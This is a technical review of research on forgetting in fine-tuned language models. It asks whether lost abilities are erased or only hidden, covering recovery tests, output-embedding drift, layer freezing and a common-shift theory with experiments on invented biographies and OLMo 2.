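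If a few-shot prompt fails to recover an ability, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning erased it, because fine-tuning may have impaired the model's capacity to use examples in a prompt. A plain instruction might still work.

Jiang and colleagues still conclude that the old abilities mostly survive. They study function vectors, which summarize a task as the combined output of a few attention heads while the model reads examples of the task. They attribute forgetting mainly to a change in which function an input activates, and much less to overwriting the functions themselves. Some scores also recovered during later training. In one series of tasks, Llama2-7b-chat's score for counting objects fell to 67% of its original level after the second task, then reached 122% two tasks later.

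### Text patterns first, knowledge later

The way a model responds can change while its knowledge stays much the same. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that when chat models were fine-tuned further to teach them new knowledge, their scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 8 to 15 points, while scores on MMLU and GPQA, which depend more on knowledge, barely moved. Tasks that had improved more during post-training tended to fall more afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.9. The models were drifting back towards their behaviour before post-training. However, mathematics and coding scores also fell, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether those skills were hidden or partly erased.

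Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, looked for the point at which fine-tuning begins to remove a model's knowledge rather than only change its style. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses, for ten epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they copied the model and "restored" the copy by training it for one epoch on ordinary web text with as many tokens as Alpaca. They chose text that a Llama model could already predict easily, so that it would bring back the old style and add little knowledge. Then they tested the original, fine-tuned and restored models on MMLU and on ARC, another multiple-choice benchmark.

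In the early epochs, the fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model mostly scored below the original, but the restored copies matched or exceeded the original's scores. Zhang and colleagues call this stage "pseudo forgetting". After about four epochs, restoration still raised the scores but no longer brought them back to the original level. This second stage, "actual forgetting", began after two epochs in the 13-billion-weight model. Over the same period, the models memorized more and more of the Alpaca responses and became more certain of their benchmark answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both changes may have caused the loss.

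The later stage shows that a loss can persist after the old text style returns. This is consistent with erasure, but one epoch of web text is only one recovery test, and longer or better chosen training might have recovered more. The differences were also small, with all the smaller model's MMLU scores between about 41% and 47%. Some restored copies beat the original, so the web text may have improved the scores by itself.

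The early stage isn't a simple case of format loss either. Within a few steps of fine-tuning, the models gave over 95% of their probability to answers in the expected form, and this held throughout, so they were losing points by choosing the wrong option. The scores recovered through retraining, which doesn't show that any prompt could have restored them.

### Captions that turn into counts

The change of form is clear in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in turn and tested it after each one on eight other benchmarks, including ones for reading charts and documents. The average benchmark score fell from 0.76 to 0.63 after the model learned to count objects. Training on the next task, answering questions about medical images, brought the average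 back to 0.74.

The medical images gave the model no practice in reading charts or documents, so most of the missing ability was probably still in the weights. When Zhu and colleagues moved the counting tasks elsewhere in the series, scores again recovered after the next task.

The researchers suspected that training on the counting task had made the model too ready to produce numbers. To measure this, they had it describe 100 images and recorded, at each position in the description, the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three". The average of these probabilities correlated at 0.84 with forgetting, across training steps and methods. The descriptions also changed. Before training on the counting task, a model described a picture as a pair of knitted boots with orange soles. Afterwards it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognized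 the boots and their colours, but responded as if it had been asked to count them.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities tend to rise during training. The reversal is more persuasive, since the number probabilities fell again during the medical training while the benchmark scores recovered. The scores did not recover fully, which Zhu and colleagues suggest is because the medical task introduced a milder bias, but some real loss of ability would have the same effect. They also obtained the recovery through further training, not a new prompt.

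They used this explanation to find a way to prevent the problem. Each layer of the language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and the feed-forward blocks in the last few layers caused most of the shift in output. Training the whole language model raised scores on the new tasks by 31.8 points and lowered them on the other benchmarks by 23.3, averaged over three orders of the tasks. Training the first two matrices in each feed-forward block and freezing the last, which writes the block's result back into the network, led to a gain of 30.5 and a loss of 2.1. Training only the attention matrices led to a gain of 24.9 and a loss of 0.6. The pattern was similar in two other models, although even attention-only training lowered LLaVA-NeXT's scores on the other benchmarks by 7.7 points.

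### A loss near the output that resists repair

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) describe a case where damage close to the output is not easy to undo. They trained models with 160 million to 12 billion weights on new text, mainly Korean, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the kinds of text the models already knew, such as English and code.

At its last step, a language model gives each token t a score h · w(t). Here h is the final hidden state, and w(t) is the token's output embedding, a list of weights that belongs to that token alone. The gradient of the loss for w(t) is

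(p(t) − 1) h if t is the correct next token, and p(t) h if it is not,

where p(t) is the probability the model gave to t. Most English words are never the correct token in Korean text, so every training step pushes their output embeddings away from h and makes them less probable. The push is minute, because p(t) is already close to zero. But Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each step to roughly

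η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a tiny constant. If the gradient is small but always points the same way, m and √v are about equal, and the weight moves by nearly the full η each time. The embeddings of the absent words therefore drift a long way.

Han and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the network during training. In five settings, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without harming the learning of Korean. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network prevented at most 12%. A simpler fix was to raise ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, so that weights with tiny gradients barely change. This prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight models, and the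 eighth was unstable at its usual learning rate.

The damage depends on the vocabulary of the new data. Training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on mathematical text raised its loss on old text by 0.04, compared with 0.66 for Korean. With the English-language Alpaca data, most of the forgetting came from the body of the network.

In three models trained on Korean, 66% to 81% of the squared movement of the absent tokens' embeddings lay along a single direction, but subtracting this shared movement after training recovered at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting all of it erased between 8% and 134% of what the models had learned of Korean. A figure above 100% means that the model ended up worse at Korean than before training.

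The rest of the movement explains why. When Han and colleagues removed it and kept the shared drift, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. As the embeddings drifted, training had apparently made smaller adjustments that partly protected the old predictions. Those adjustments compensate for the drift, so they no longer fit the network when only the drift is corrected. Moving all the weights part of the way back to their original values worked better. In one model, this reversed between 11% and 81% of the forgetting but lost between 1% and 30% of the new learning. The original weights also contain the old knowledge, so moving toward them can restore some of it even if fine-tuning had erased it.

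A better prompt is unlikely to solve this problem. Han and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary passages of English and code, where the preceding words make it obvious that the next one will not be Korean. If training had only shifted the prior odds towards Korean, a few words of English should have corrected them. Yet in the Qwen2.5-0.5B model the average loss on old text rose by 0.63, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by almost half. The failed edits, which were calculated corrections for the drift, do not prove that the old knowledge was erased, because a short period of training on English could readjust the embeddings and the rest of the network together.

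## Loss of task alignment, which brief retraining can undo

A short period of further training sometimes restores an ability that no prompt brings back. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, a model's accuracy on old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, but after retraining on half of those questions, it could again answer almost all of the other half. They concluded that the model had kept its knowledge and lost only its task alignment. The evidence that it kept its knowledge is strong, but what it lost is less clear.

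### An experiment with invented people

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people and trained a small model from scratch, so that they would know exactly which facts were in the model's training data and how often each appeared. Each person has a name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and the employer's city. A program drew these at random from lists, such as 200 cities and 300 universities, so no attribute predicts another, except that the employer determines its city. The program then wrote five short biographies of each person from sentence templates.

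The main experiment uses 120,000 of these people and has three stages:

1. Pretraining. The model reads the biographies of 100,000 people, over 80,000 training steps.
2. Task 0. It learns to answer questions about people from that group, such as "What is the birth city of Curtis Chase Emley?" It already has the facts, so it only has to learn how to give them as answers. An appendix puts the number of people in this stage at 50,000.
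3. Task 1. It learns to answer the same six questions about 20,000 new people. It has never read their biographies, so it has to learn the facts from the questions and answers.

The collapse came within the first 150 steps of Task 1. Each step covers 48 questions, so by then the model had seen 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions, or 6%. By the end of Task 1, after about 25 passes through the new questions, it answered 99.9% of them correctly and 11% of the old ones.

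For the recovery test, the researchers retrained copies of the model for one pass over half of the Task 0 questions, then tested them on the other half. Copies saved during the first 150 steps of Task 1 scored nearly 100%, and a copy saved at the end scored 96%. Picking a birth city from the list at random would be correct 0.5% of the time.

In this result, the collapse curve shows the average probability of the first token of the correct answer, while the recovery curve counts only fully correct answers. This difference doesn't weaken the result, because the recovered model passed the stricter test.

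The brief retraining used half of the questions about 50,000 people, which is 150,000 questions, or about 3,100 steps at the same batch size. That is a twentieth of the original Task 0 training, but about 20 times as long as the collapse took. The missing 4% at the end may also be real erasure. The paper's formal definition of spurious forgetting requires performance to return fully to its old level, which strictly happened only for the early copies.

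Further runs rule out a sudden disruption at the start of training as the cause. With the AdamW optimizer, the collapse came after about 200 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and after about 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. With plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps before the collapse from 3,000 to 6,000, as expected if the old answers fail once the weights have moved a certain distance. The effect also depended on the amount of new material. In runs with several tasks in a row, it was faint when each task covered 20 or 200 people and clear at 2,000.

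### Evidence from inside the network

Zheng and colleagues looked for signs of lost alignment in the loss, the weights and the hidden states. They mapped the loss on a plane whose two axes are the weight change during the first 150 steps of Task 1 and the change during the remaining steps. Along the first axis, the loss on new questions falls steeply while the loss on old ones climbs, so the two tasks initially pull the weights in opposite directions. The model does not do well at both tasks anywhere on this plane. When the researchers mixed in 20% of the old questions, the weights still moved in the harmful direction at first but then reached values that suited both tasks. The map confirms when the damage happens, but it can't show whether the facts were hidden or erased, because the loss would climb the same way in either case.

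To compare changes to the weights, the researchers found the main directions in which each stage of training had changed a matrix, then measured the average angle between the directions of two stages. An angle near zero means that both stages changed the matrix in the same directions, and 90 degrees means that the directions were unrelated. The first 150 steps of Task 1 used nearly the same directions as Task 0 had. Later steps used different ones, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input. The researchers infer that the early steps undo the training from Task 0.

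The angles cannot show whether the second update reverses the first or extends it, because the two updates can share a set of directions in either case. Large sets of directions also overlap by chance. In the 768-dimensional space of the model's hidden states, a random direction lies only about 45 degrees from a typical set of 384 directions. A baseline from random updates would make the measured angles easier to interpret.

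Zheng and colleagues tracked the leading principal component of the hidden states, which is the direction along which the states vary most. It moved during Task 0, again between steps 100 and 150 of Task 1, and again over the later steps. But over Task 1 as a whole it barely moved, because the shifts cancelled out. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tasks are compatible underneath. However, the model still failed about nine in ten Task 0 questions at the end of Task 1, so this component can return close to its earlier direction without the model recovering the answers.

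### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper also offers a mathematical argument that such shifts leave knowledge intact. It replaces the transformer with a stack of L linear layers,

X(l) = (W(l) + I) X(l−1),

where X(l) holds the hidden states after layer l, and the identity matrix I passes the input through unchanged. The weights W in each layer are small, with size at most δ. Fine-tuning changes them by ΔW, of size at most ε, and this change is orthogonal to the existing weights: WᵀΔW = 0.

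For a single layer with output Y = WX, the orthogonality condition has a simple consequence. The output changes by ΔY = ΔWX, and

YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0,

so the change is at right angles to everything the layer produced before. The paper then argues that the same nearly holds in the full stack, where the part of the shift along the leading principal component is at most of order δ + ε.

That bound is too loose to support the conclusion. The shift in a layer is at most ε times the size of its input, and a vector's component in any direction is no longer than the vector itself, so the bound would hold regardless of the shift's direction. If W is zero, for example, every small update satisfies the assumptions, including one that moves the hidden states directly along their leading component.

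The assumptions are also far from a real transformer, which has attention, normalization and other nonlinear steps. For a square weight matrix of full rank, the only orthogonal update is zero. The measured angles don't support the orthogonality assumption either, because most of them compare two updates, while the theorem concerns an update and the weights it changes. In the nearest comparison available, Task 0 changed most matrices in almost the same directions as pretraining had, with the input embeddings as the main exception. Even a sound theorem of this kind would describe only the direction of a shift and wouldn't show whether the later layers can still extract a birth date from the shifted states.

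A second result bounds the total shift at the output by

Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖X(0)‖.

Freezing some layers lowers this bound because fewer layers then contribute to the shift. By this formula alone, freezing the top layers would work just as well as freezing the bottom ones. The researchers chose the bottom layers because their measurements showed the shifts starting there.

### Freezing the bottom layers

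Freezing helped, whether or not the theory is right. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly at the end of Task 1.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection | 13.3 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| LAMOL | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Task vector | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing the bottom 8 layers | 39.7 | 99.9 |
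| Freezing the bottom 7 layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that seem important for the old task. LAMOL has the model generate questions like the old ones and then trains on them, but many of those it generated here were wrong or repeated. The task vector method subtracts part of the early weight change after training. In another setting, it reached 30.8% on the old questions but fell to 95.8% on the new ones. Gradient projection removes the direction of the early collapse from every training step. It may have failed because that direction varied between runs, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.4 across ten runs.

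Freezing beats all of these methods without any old data, raising the share of old answers the model still gets right from 11% to 44%. But retraining can restore 96% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, so freezing prevents only about two-fifths of the recoverable loss. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that replay does far better.

### Drops and rebounds in larger models

Accuracy also drops and rebounds in real language models. TRACE is a benchmark of eight tasks that a model learns one after another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71% on FOMC, a task about the tone of financial statements, just after training on it. The score fell to 30% after the next task and to zero after ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Training on NumGLUE-cm, an arithmetic task, then raised it to 62%. The score on C-STANCE, a task about the stance of Chinese social media posts, also fell to zero after ScienceQA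 and recovered to 42% after NumGLUE-cm.

As with the multimodal models that Zhu and colleagues studied, the task that restored the scores gave no practice in the old tasks, so most of the lost ability must still have been in the weights. The scores of zero also suggest format loss, because a model that had lost the knowledge it needed would still guess a label and sometimes be right.

The ScienceQA score fell from 59% to 25% after the next task and never recovered, ending at 24%. Freezing layers made no difference to that final score, although in the best setting it raised the average over all eight tasks from 47.4 to 53.2. About 60% of that gain came from NumGLUE-cm, which ended at 56% instead of 27%. Some of the detailed figures need checking. Seven consecutive C-STANCE scores are identical to two decimal places in the runs with one and two frozen layers, which is very unlikely for separate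 training runs.

A wrong answer format probably also explains much of the damage from mathematics training. One pass through MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on five general benchmarks from 68.9 to 22.7 at the higher of two learning rates. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 84 to 9, far below chance. At a quarter of that learning rate, the average fell only to 64.2, or to 66.1 with a single layer frozen.

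Forgetting followed a different pattern when the new material consisted of real facts. The researchers taught the same model 10,000 facts in ten batches. Without freezing, its accuracy on the first batch fell almost steadily from 99.8% to 21.2%, without a sizeable rebound. Freezing one layer after the first batch raised the final average accuracy across all ten batches from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%. The model with six frozen layers still learned each new batch almost perfectly, but then forgot it faster. It also scored only 73% on reworded questions about the first batch just after learning it, compared with 97% without freezing. The remaining layers may have had too little room for all the facts. Without a recovery test, however, it is unclear how much of the decline was erasure.

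### What the model had lost

The paper describes performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge. This would be informative if both were measured separately, but the recovery test measures only knowledge, and alignment is whatever accounts for the rest of the fall in performance. Taken literally, the sum also gives odd values for alignment. Performance and knowledge both started near 100%, which puts alignment at about zero. Performance ended at 11% and knowledge at 96%, which puts alignment at −85 points.

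The term "task alignment" also fits the experiment awkwardly, because Task 1 asks the same six questions as Task 0, in the same format. At the end of training, the model answers almost every question about the birth cities of people in Task 1, so it can still interpret such questions and give the right kind of answer. But it can no longer use the name of a person from Task 0 to recall a fact it learned from that person's biography. This loss of access is narrower than forgetting how to do a kind of task.

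Two tests could separate the possibilities. The first would put an old person's biography in the prompt and ask the usual question. A correct answer would show that the model can still answer questions about old people when the prompt contains the fact. The second would give the model the start of a biography sentence, such as "Curtis Chase Emley was welcomed into the world in", and let it continue. If it completed the sentence correctly, the fact would be accessible without retraining, and the model would be failing only to recall it when asked the question.

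The retraining used old questions, which a developer may not have in practice. This doesn't undermine the result, because the tested facts were not among those questions. A more serious limit is how often these facts were repeated in training. Pretraining covered about 3.9 billion tokens, or 39,000 for each person, and a biography takes up roughly a hundred, so each person's biography appeared several hundred times. Many facts in a real model's training data appear only a few times, and they may be easier to erase.

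The experiment shows that a model can fail nearly nine in ten questions while its weights still hold almost all the answers. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models, and the 96% figure can't be used to estimate how much those models retain.

Other work supports the general claim. Sun and colleagues restored some old abilities by changing only the prompt, and Palit and colleagues ran a close variant of the biography experiment with a small transformer. The model learned facts about 4,000 invented people and then trained on 500 new ones. In some runs, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly returned, even though it was training only on new facts. But this happened when the new people's attributes came from only half of the possible values. When they came from all of the possible values, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, recall of the old facts declined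 slowly and steadily.

The difference may come from the training stages. Zheng and colleagues' model learned its facts from biographies and only later learned to answer questions about them. The other model learned the facts and how to state them at the same time, so it had no separate, later skill to lose. If this is right, the sudden collapse depends on the question-answering stage, and changing when that stage happens would be a good test.

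### A proposed detector

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, from December 2025, might appear to provide independent confirmation. It describes a program that monitors training and classifies each loss as spurious or true, with 86% to 91% accuracy on Qwen models of 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The program combines three quantities: an alignment score A, which compares the model's output with the correct answer; the similarity of its hidden states before and after training; and the size of the gradient. It computes

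R = 0.4A + 0.4 × similarity + 0.2 × gradient size,

S = 0.4(1 − A) + 0.4R + 0.2 × fall in performance,

and calls a loss spurious when R and S both exceed 0.6 and the alignment extends over no more than the first five tokens of the answer.

The paper's example of detected forgetting does not meet these conditions. It has an alignment score of 0.48, a gradient size of 0.12 and an accuracy of 68.3%. Even if the hidden states had not changed, R would be 0.62. Performance can have fallen by at most 0.317, so S would be at most 0.52, which is below the threshold.

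The labels are a bigger problem because they coincide with the training recipes. The experiment produced "spurious" cases by freezing the bottom 30% of the layers, the remedy Zheng and colleagues proposed for spurious forgetting, and "true" cases by training for ten passes with little old data. A detector could tell these apart by recognizing the recipe, without detecting whether knowledge survived. The definitions of the two types also use alignment scores and hidden-state similarity, which are among the detector's inputs. A fair evaluation would label each case with a recovery test on held-out facts.

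The paper shows other signs of carelessness. It reports fine-tuning the models through Ollama, which is software for running models rather than training them, and several entries in its reference list have a placeholder instead of authors' names. It also credits Zheng and colleagues with finding that the harmful updates mainly affect the output layer, but they located those updates in the bottom layers.

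## How learning new facts can hide old ones

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain their model on old questions before it could answer them again, but old facts can also return while a network trains on something else. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) showed that when a network recalls a set of associations imperfectly, training it on a new, unrelated set usually improves its recall of the old one. Palit and colleagues found a more dramatic effect in transformers, where fine-tuning on new facts hides many old facts and then partly reveals them again.

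Their transformer learned the biographies of 4,000 invented people. The researchers had split the possible answers for each attribute, such as the list of cities, at random into two halves. Call them red and blue. Half of the people had only red answers and the others had only blue ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people with only blue answers. The old blue facts barely suffered at first, but recall of the red facts went through three stages:

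1. Collapse. Within about 50 steps, recall fell from 100% to 12%.
2. Recovery. Recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although no red fact appeared in the training data.
3. Erosion. Recall then declined slowly and did not come back. After 1,200 steps it was 29%.

That transformer had attention layers but no feed-forward blocks. In a version with both, recall of the red facts fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, then declined to 75%.

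At the lowest point of the collapse, the transformer scored a blue answer above the correct red one, but it still ranked the correct answer above every other red answer for 86% of the red facts. Each half contained roughly 60 to 110 answers, so guessing would achieve this less than 2% of the time. These rankings suggest that the red facts had not been erased. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a rapid collapse of this kind, but described it as erasure.

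### The smallest model that shows the effect

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a network that stores pairs and returns the value when it receives the key. In a biography, the key is a person's name together with the attribute in question, and the value is the answer. All questions about birth cities resemble one another, so their keys have something in common. The model represents this by giving every key the form

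k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e.

Here μ is a vector of length 1 that all keys share, e is a random vector of length 1 that belongs to one fact, and α sets how much of the key is shared. The dot product of two keys, which measures their similarity, is close to α because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In the simulations, which use 128 dimensions, the dot product of two such random vectors is typically about 0.09 above or below zero.

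The network then computes

h = Wk, x = √d · h/‖h‖, logits = Ux.

The matrix W turns the key into a hidden state h with d numbers. Normalization rescales every hidden state to the same length, √d, as it does in each transformer block. The readout U gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. There were 16 red and 16 blue answers. The network first learned 128 facts with red answers and 128 with blue answers, and then 128 new facts with blue answers.

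### Why the old facts move together

Consider a single training step on one new fact. Let δ be its error, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to its hidden state. With learning rate η, the step changes W by −η δ k(new)ᵀ. This improves the new fact's hidden state, but the old keys also pass through W, so the hidden state of each old fact moves by

−η δ (k(new) · k(old)) ≈ −ηα δ.

Averaging over all the new facts and treating training as continuous gives

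dh(old)/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the mean error on the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed. This is the common shift. In the simulations, the formula matched the actual movement to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

Much of the error cancels in the average because different new facts have different blue answers. But the model initially spreads its predictions for new people over both red and blue answers, while all the correct answers are blue, so the errors share a shift from red to blue that remains after averaging. This shared part acts quickly because it reaches every hidden state with weight α, which was 0.5 in the simulations, whereas each new fact's own error reaches its own state with weight 1/128. The network therefore comes to favour blue answers long before it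 learns which blue answer belongs to which person.

In a hypothetical case, the correct answer to an old question is Oslo, a red answer with a logit of 5. The highest-scoring blue answer, Cairo, has a logit of 3, and another red answer, Lima, has a logit of 2. The common shift then adds 3 to the logit of every blue answer.

| Answer | Logit before fine-tuning | After the shift | With the shift subtracted |
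|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo (red, correct) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lima (red) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cairo (blue) | 3 | 6 | 3 |

If these were the only candidates, the probability of Oslo would fall from 84% to 27%, and the model would answer "Cairo". But Oslo is still 20 times as probable as Lima. Subtracting 3 from the score of every blue answer makes Oslo the top answer again, and this correction uses no information about the question. Accuracy on the old blue facts doesn't collapse because the shift raises the scores of their correct answers along with those of the other blue answers.

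### Why normalization withdraws the shift

Each hidden state has a shared part and an individual part, which distinguishes one fact from another. The common shift lengthens the shared part, and because normalization fixes the total length, the individual part shrinks. At first this reduces the loss on the new facts, because the network confidently predicts wrong answers about people it has never seen.

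Once the network has learned the new facts, the part of each hidden state that is specific to its fact points to the correct answer, so shrinking that part raises the loss. Gradient descent then reverses the shift. The hidden states for the old facts move with those for the new ones, so the network can recall the old facts again.

Palit and colleagues derived an equation for the length s of the shift. Under simplifying assumptions, s grows or shrinks according to the sign of

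σ · m(shared) − s · m(individual),

where σ is the length of the individual parts. The margin m(shared) measures how strongly the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the network's current predictions, and m(individual) measures the same for their individual parts. Suppose σ is 1, s is 2 and m(shared) is 0.1. While the individual parts are wrong, with a margin of −0.5, the expression equals 1.1 and the shift grows. When that margin reaches +0.5, the expression equals −0.9 and the shift shrinks.

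Removing the ingredients one at a time supports this account. The collapse is slower when the keys share less, and when they share little enough, the network forgets the old facts only gradually. Forgetting is also gradual when the new answers come from both halves. The old states still move together nearly as far, but the push towards blue is only a tenth as strong, so a common movement does little damage unless it favours the wrong answers. Without normalization, the old facts collapse and never recover, because the second term in the expression disappears.

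Recovery is incomplete even with all three ingredients. The force that removes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts shrink, so part of the shift can remain. The readout also keeps some of its bias towards blue answers. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Each new fact also moves the old states slightly, because its key happens to be a little similar to the old facts' keys. These movements differ between old facts, and nothing reverses them. When the network got a red fact wrong, it gave the most similar new fact's answer twice as often as a random new fact's answer. In the Oslo example, this would be like raising Cairo by a further 2.5 for that one question. Subtracting the common shift of 3 would then leave Cairo at 5.5, still ahead of Oslo.

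Preventing the collapse therefore doesn't prevent the erosion. When the researchers removed the shared direction from every training step, the network learned the new facts without the collapse. But after 5,000 steps it recalled only 45% of the red facts, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replaying 16 of the 128 red facts also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. It raised the lowest accuracy on the other red facts from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

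### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

The test on the transformer is more important, because the network was built to show the effect. For each attribute, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in logits since the start of fine-tuning over all the red facts, then subtracted that average from the logits of each fact. The collapse disappeared, and recall stayed almost perfect apart from the slow erosion. When they kept only the average change, recall collapsed and recovered by itself, though it did not fall as far. In the full model, the average change leaves red answers only slightly ahead of the alternatives, and the small fact-specific changes put many of them behind.

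This is a strong recovery test, because one correction applies to 2,000 people at once and can't contain their separate answers. The correction does reveal that the answer is red, but guessing among the red answers would be right only about 1% or 2% of the time.

The theory also predicts that when recall of the old facts begins to return should depend on how well the model has learned the new ones, regardless of the number of steps. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. But with 125 new people instead of 500, the collapse was shallower, and recall of the old facts began to return only when the model knew 89% of the new ones. A higher learning rate also made the collapse deeper, which the theory doesn't explain.

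The researchers also located the shift by restoring one group of weights at a time. The attention weights that determine what information a layer passes on accounted for 84% of the shift, and those that determine where attention goes accounted for 11%. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' earlier finding that attention patterns stayed very stable while recall collapsed.

### Removing one direction from OLMo 2

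A language model trained on real text may not meet the theory's conditions. To check, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on new facts and tested it on 422 facts about real companies, people and products. It answered 87% of the 422 correctly before fine-tuning. In one set of runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In another, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

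The old questions had many different wordings, so there was no natural group over which to average the logits. The researchers edited the weights instead. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest first. Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and writes along one direction in the output, u. If all the new facts push the hidden states the same way, that push should dominate the first piece, known as the top singular direction. The researchers subtracted this piece from the change in each of 112 matrices. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled.

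| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

Removing the top direction restored many old facts, while the random control had no effect. That direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared norm of a typical update, so most of the fine-tuning remained.

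The control is weaker than it looks, though, because a random direction has almost nothing to do with what the model learned. Unlike removing the top direction, removing a random one doesn't undo any fine-tuning. A stricter comparison would remove the second-largest direction, or shrink the whole update by 8%, which also takes away about 15% of its squared size.

Palit and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the edited model with earlier checkpoints from ordinary training that recalled just as many new facts. For the products, when both recalled 66% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old ones and the earlier checkpoint 72%. When both recalled 34% of the new facts, the figures were 88% and 73%. The edit therefore works better than stopping training early, but its benefit to a developer is smaller than the table suggests, because stopping early would have preserved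 17 of the 24 points that the edit regained at step 400.

### Arbitrary facts and predictable ones

Recall of the old facts recovered unaided only when the new facts were about invented people. Palit and colleagues attribute this to whether a subject gives a clue to its answer. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so once the model has learned to favour the new group of answers, the shared direction can't help it choose among them. The model then has to learn each fact separately, and training removes the shift. A product's name does give a clue, since a car model probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction continues to help, so m(shared) in the expression above stays positive and the shift remains. Recall of the old facts kept declining even after the model had learned every new one.

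This implies a tension between generalizing to new facts and recovering old ones. A model generalizes by using what the new facts have in common. As long as this reduces the loss, training does not push the model to reverse the shift that hides the old facts.

However, the model trained on invented people recovered only modestly, from 28% recall at step 80 to 38% at step 400, although the edit shows that at least 70% of the old facts were still retrievable. The model trained on products never recovered, but it still recalled 55% at step 400 because its recall had fallen much less.

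The explanation also relies on a comparison between two datasets that differ in other ways. For example, the products had 407 different manufacturers, while the answers for the invented people came from pools of 66 real names. Shuffling the manufacturers among the same products would be a better-controlled test. If the explanation is right, the model should then regain its recall of the old facts.

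Palit and colleagues describe their small network as deliberately extreme, and they studied only one pretrained model. They expect recovery to be weaker on real data and think the collapse may be more general. They also suggest that the shift could be a form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described, although Zheng and colleagues' experiment had no new group of answers for the model to shift toward.

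### Signs of the shift in other models

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports something close to a common shift in models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The study compared the hidden states of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the originals on unrelated web text, and the average difference still pointed towards the subject of the fine-tuning. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, it corresponded to words such as "culinary". Removing the average difference made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as one would expect if it had been hiding something. The study didn't test recall of old facts.

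Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to models from four families and then trained them on unrelated facts. The models soon failed to produce the invented answers, but they remained much better at judging whether a proposed answer was correct. Some information about the facts had evidently survived, but recognizing an answer takes less information than producing it, so part of each fact could still have been erased.

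Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether similar keys cause interference. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights the countries of 10,000 invented places. When the places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real facts the model had known fell by 10.3 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, it fell by only 2.1 points. Two intermediate kinds of name caused losses between these figures. With a million places, accuracy fell by 39 points for city-like names and by at most 4 for identifiers.

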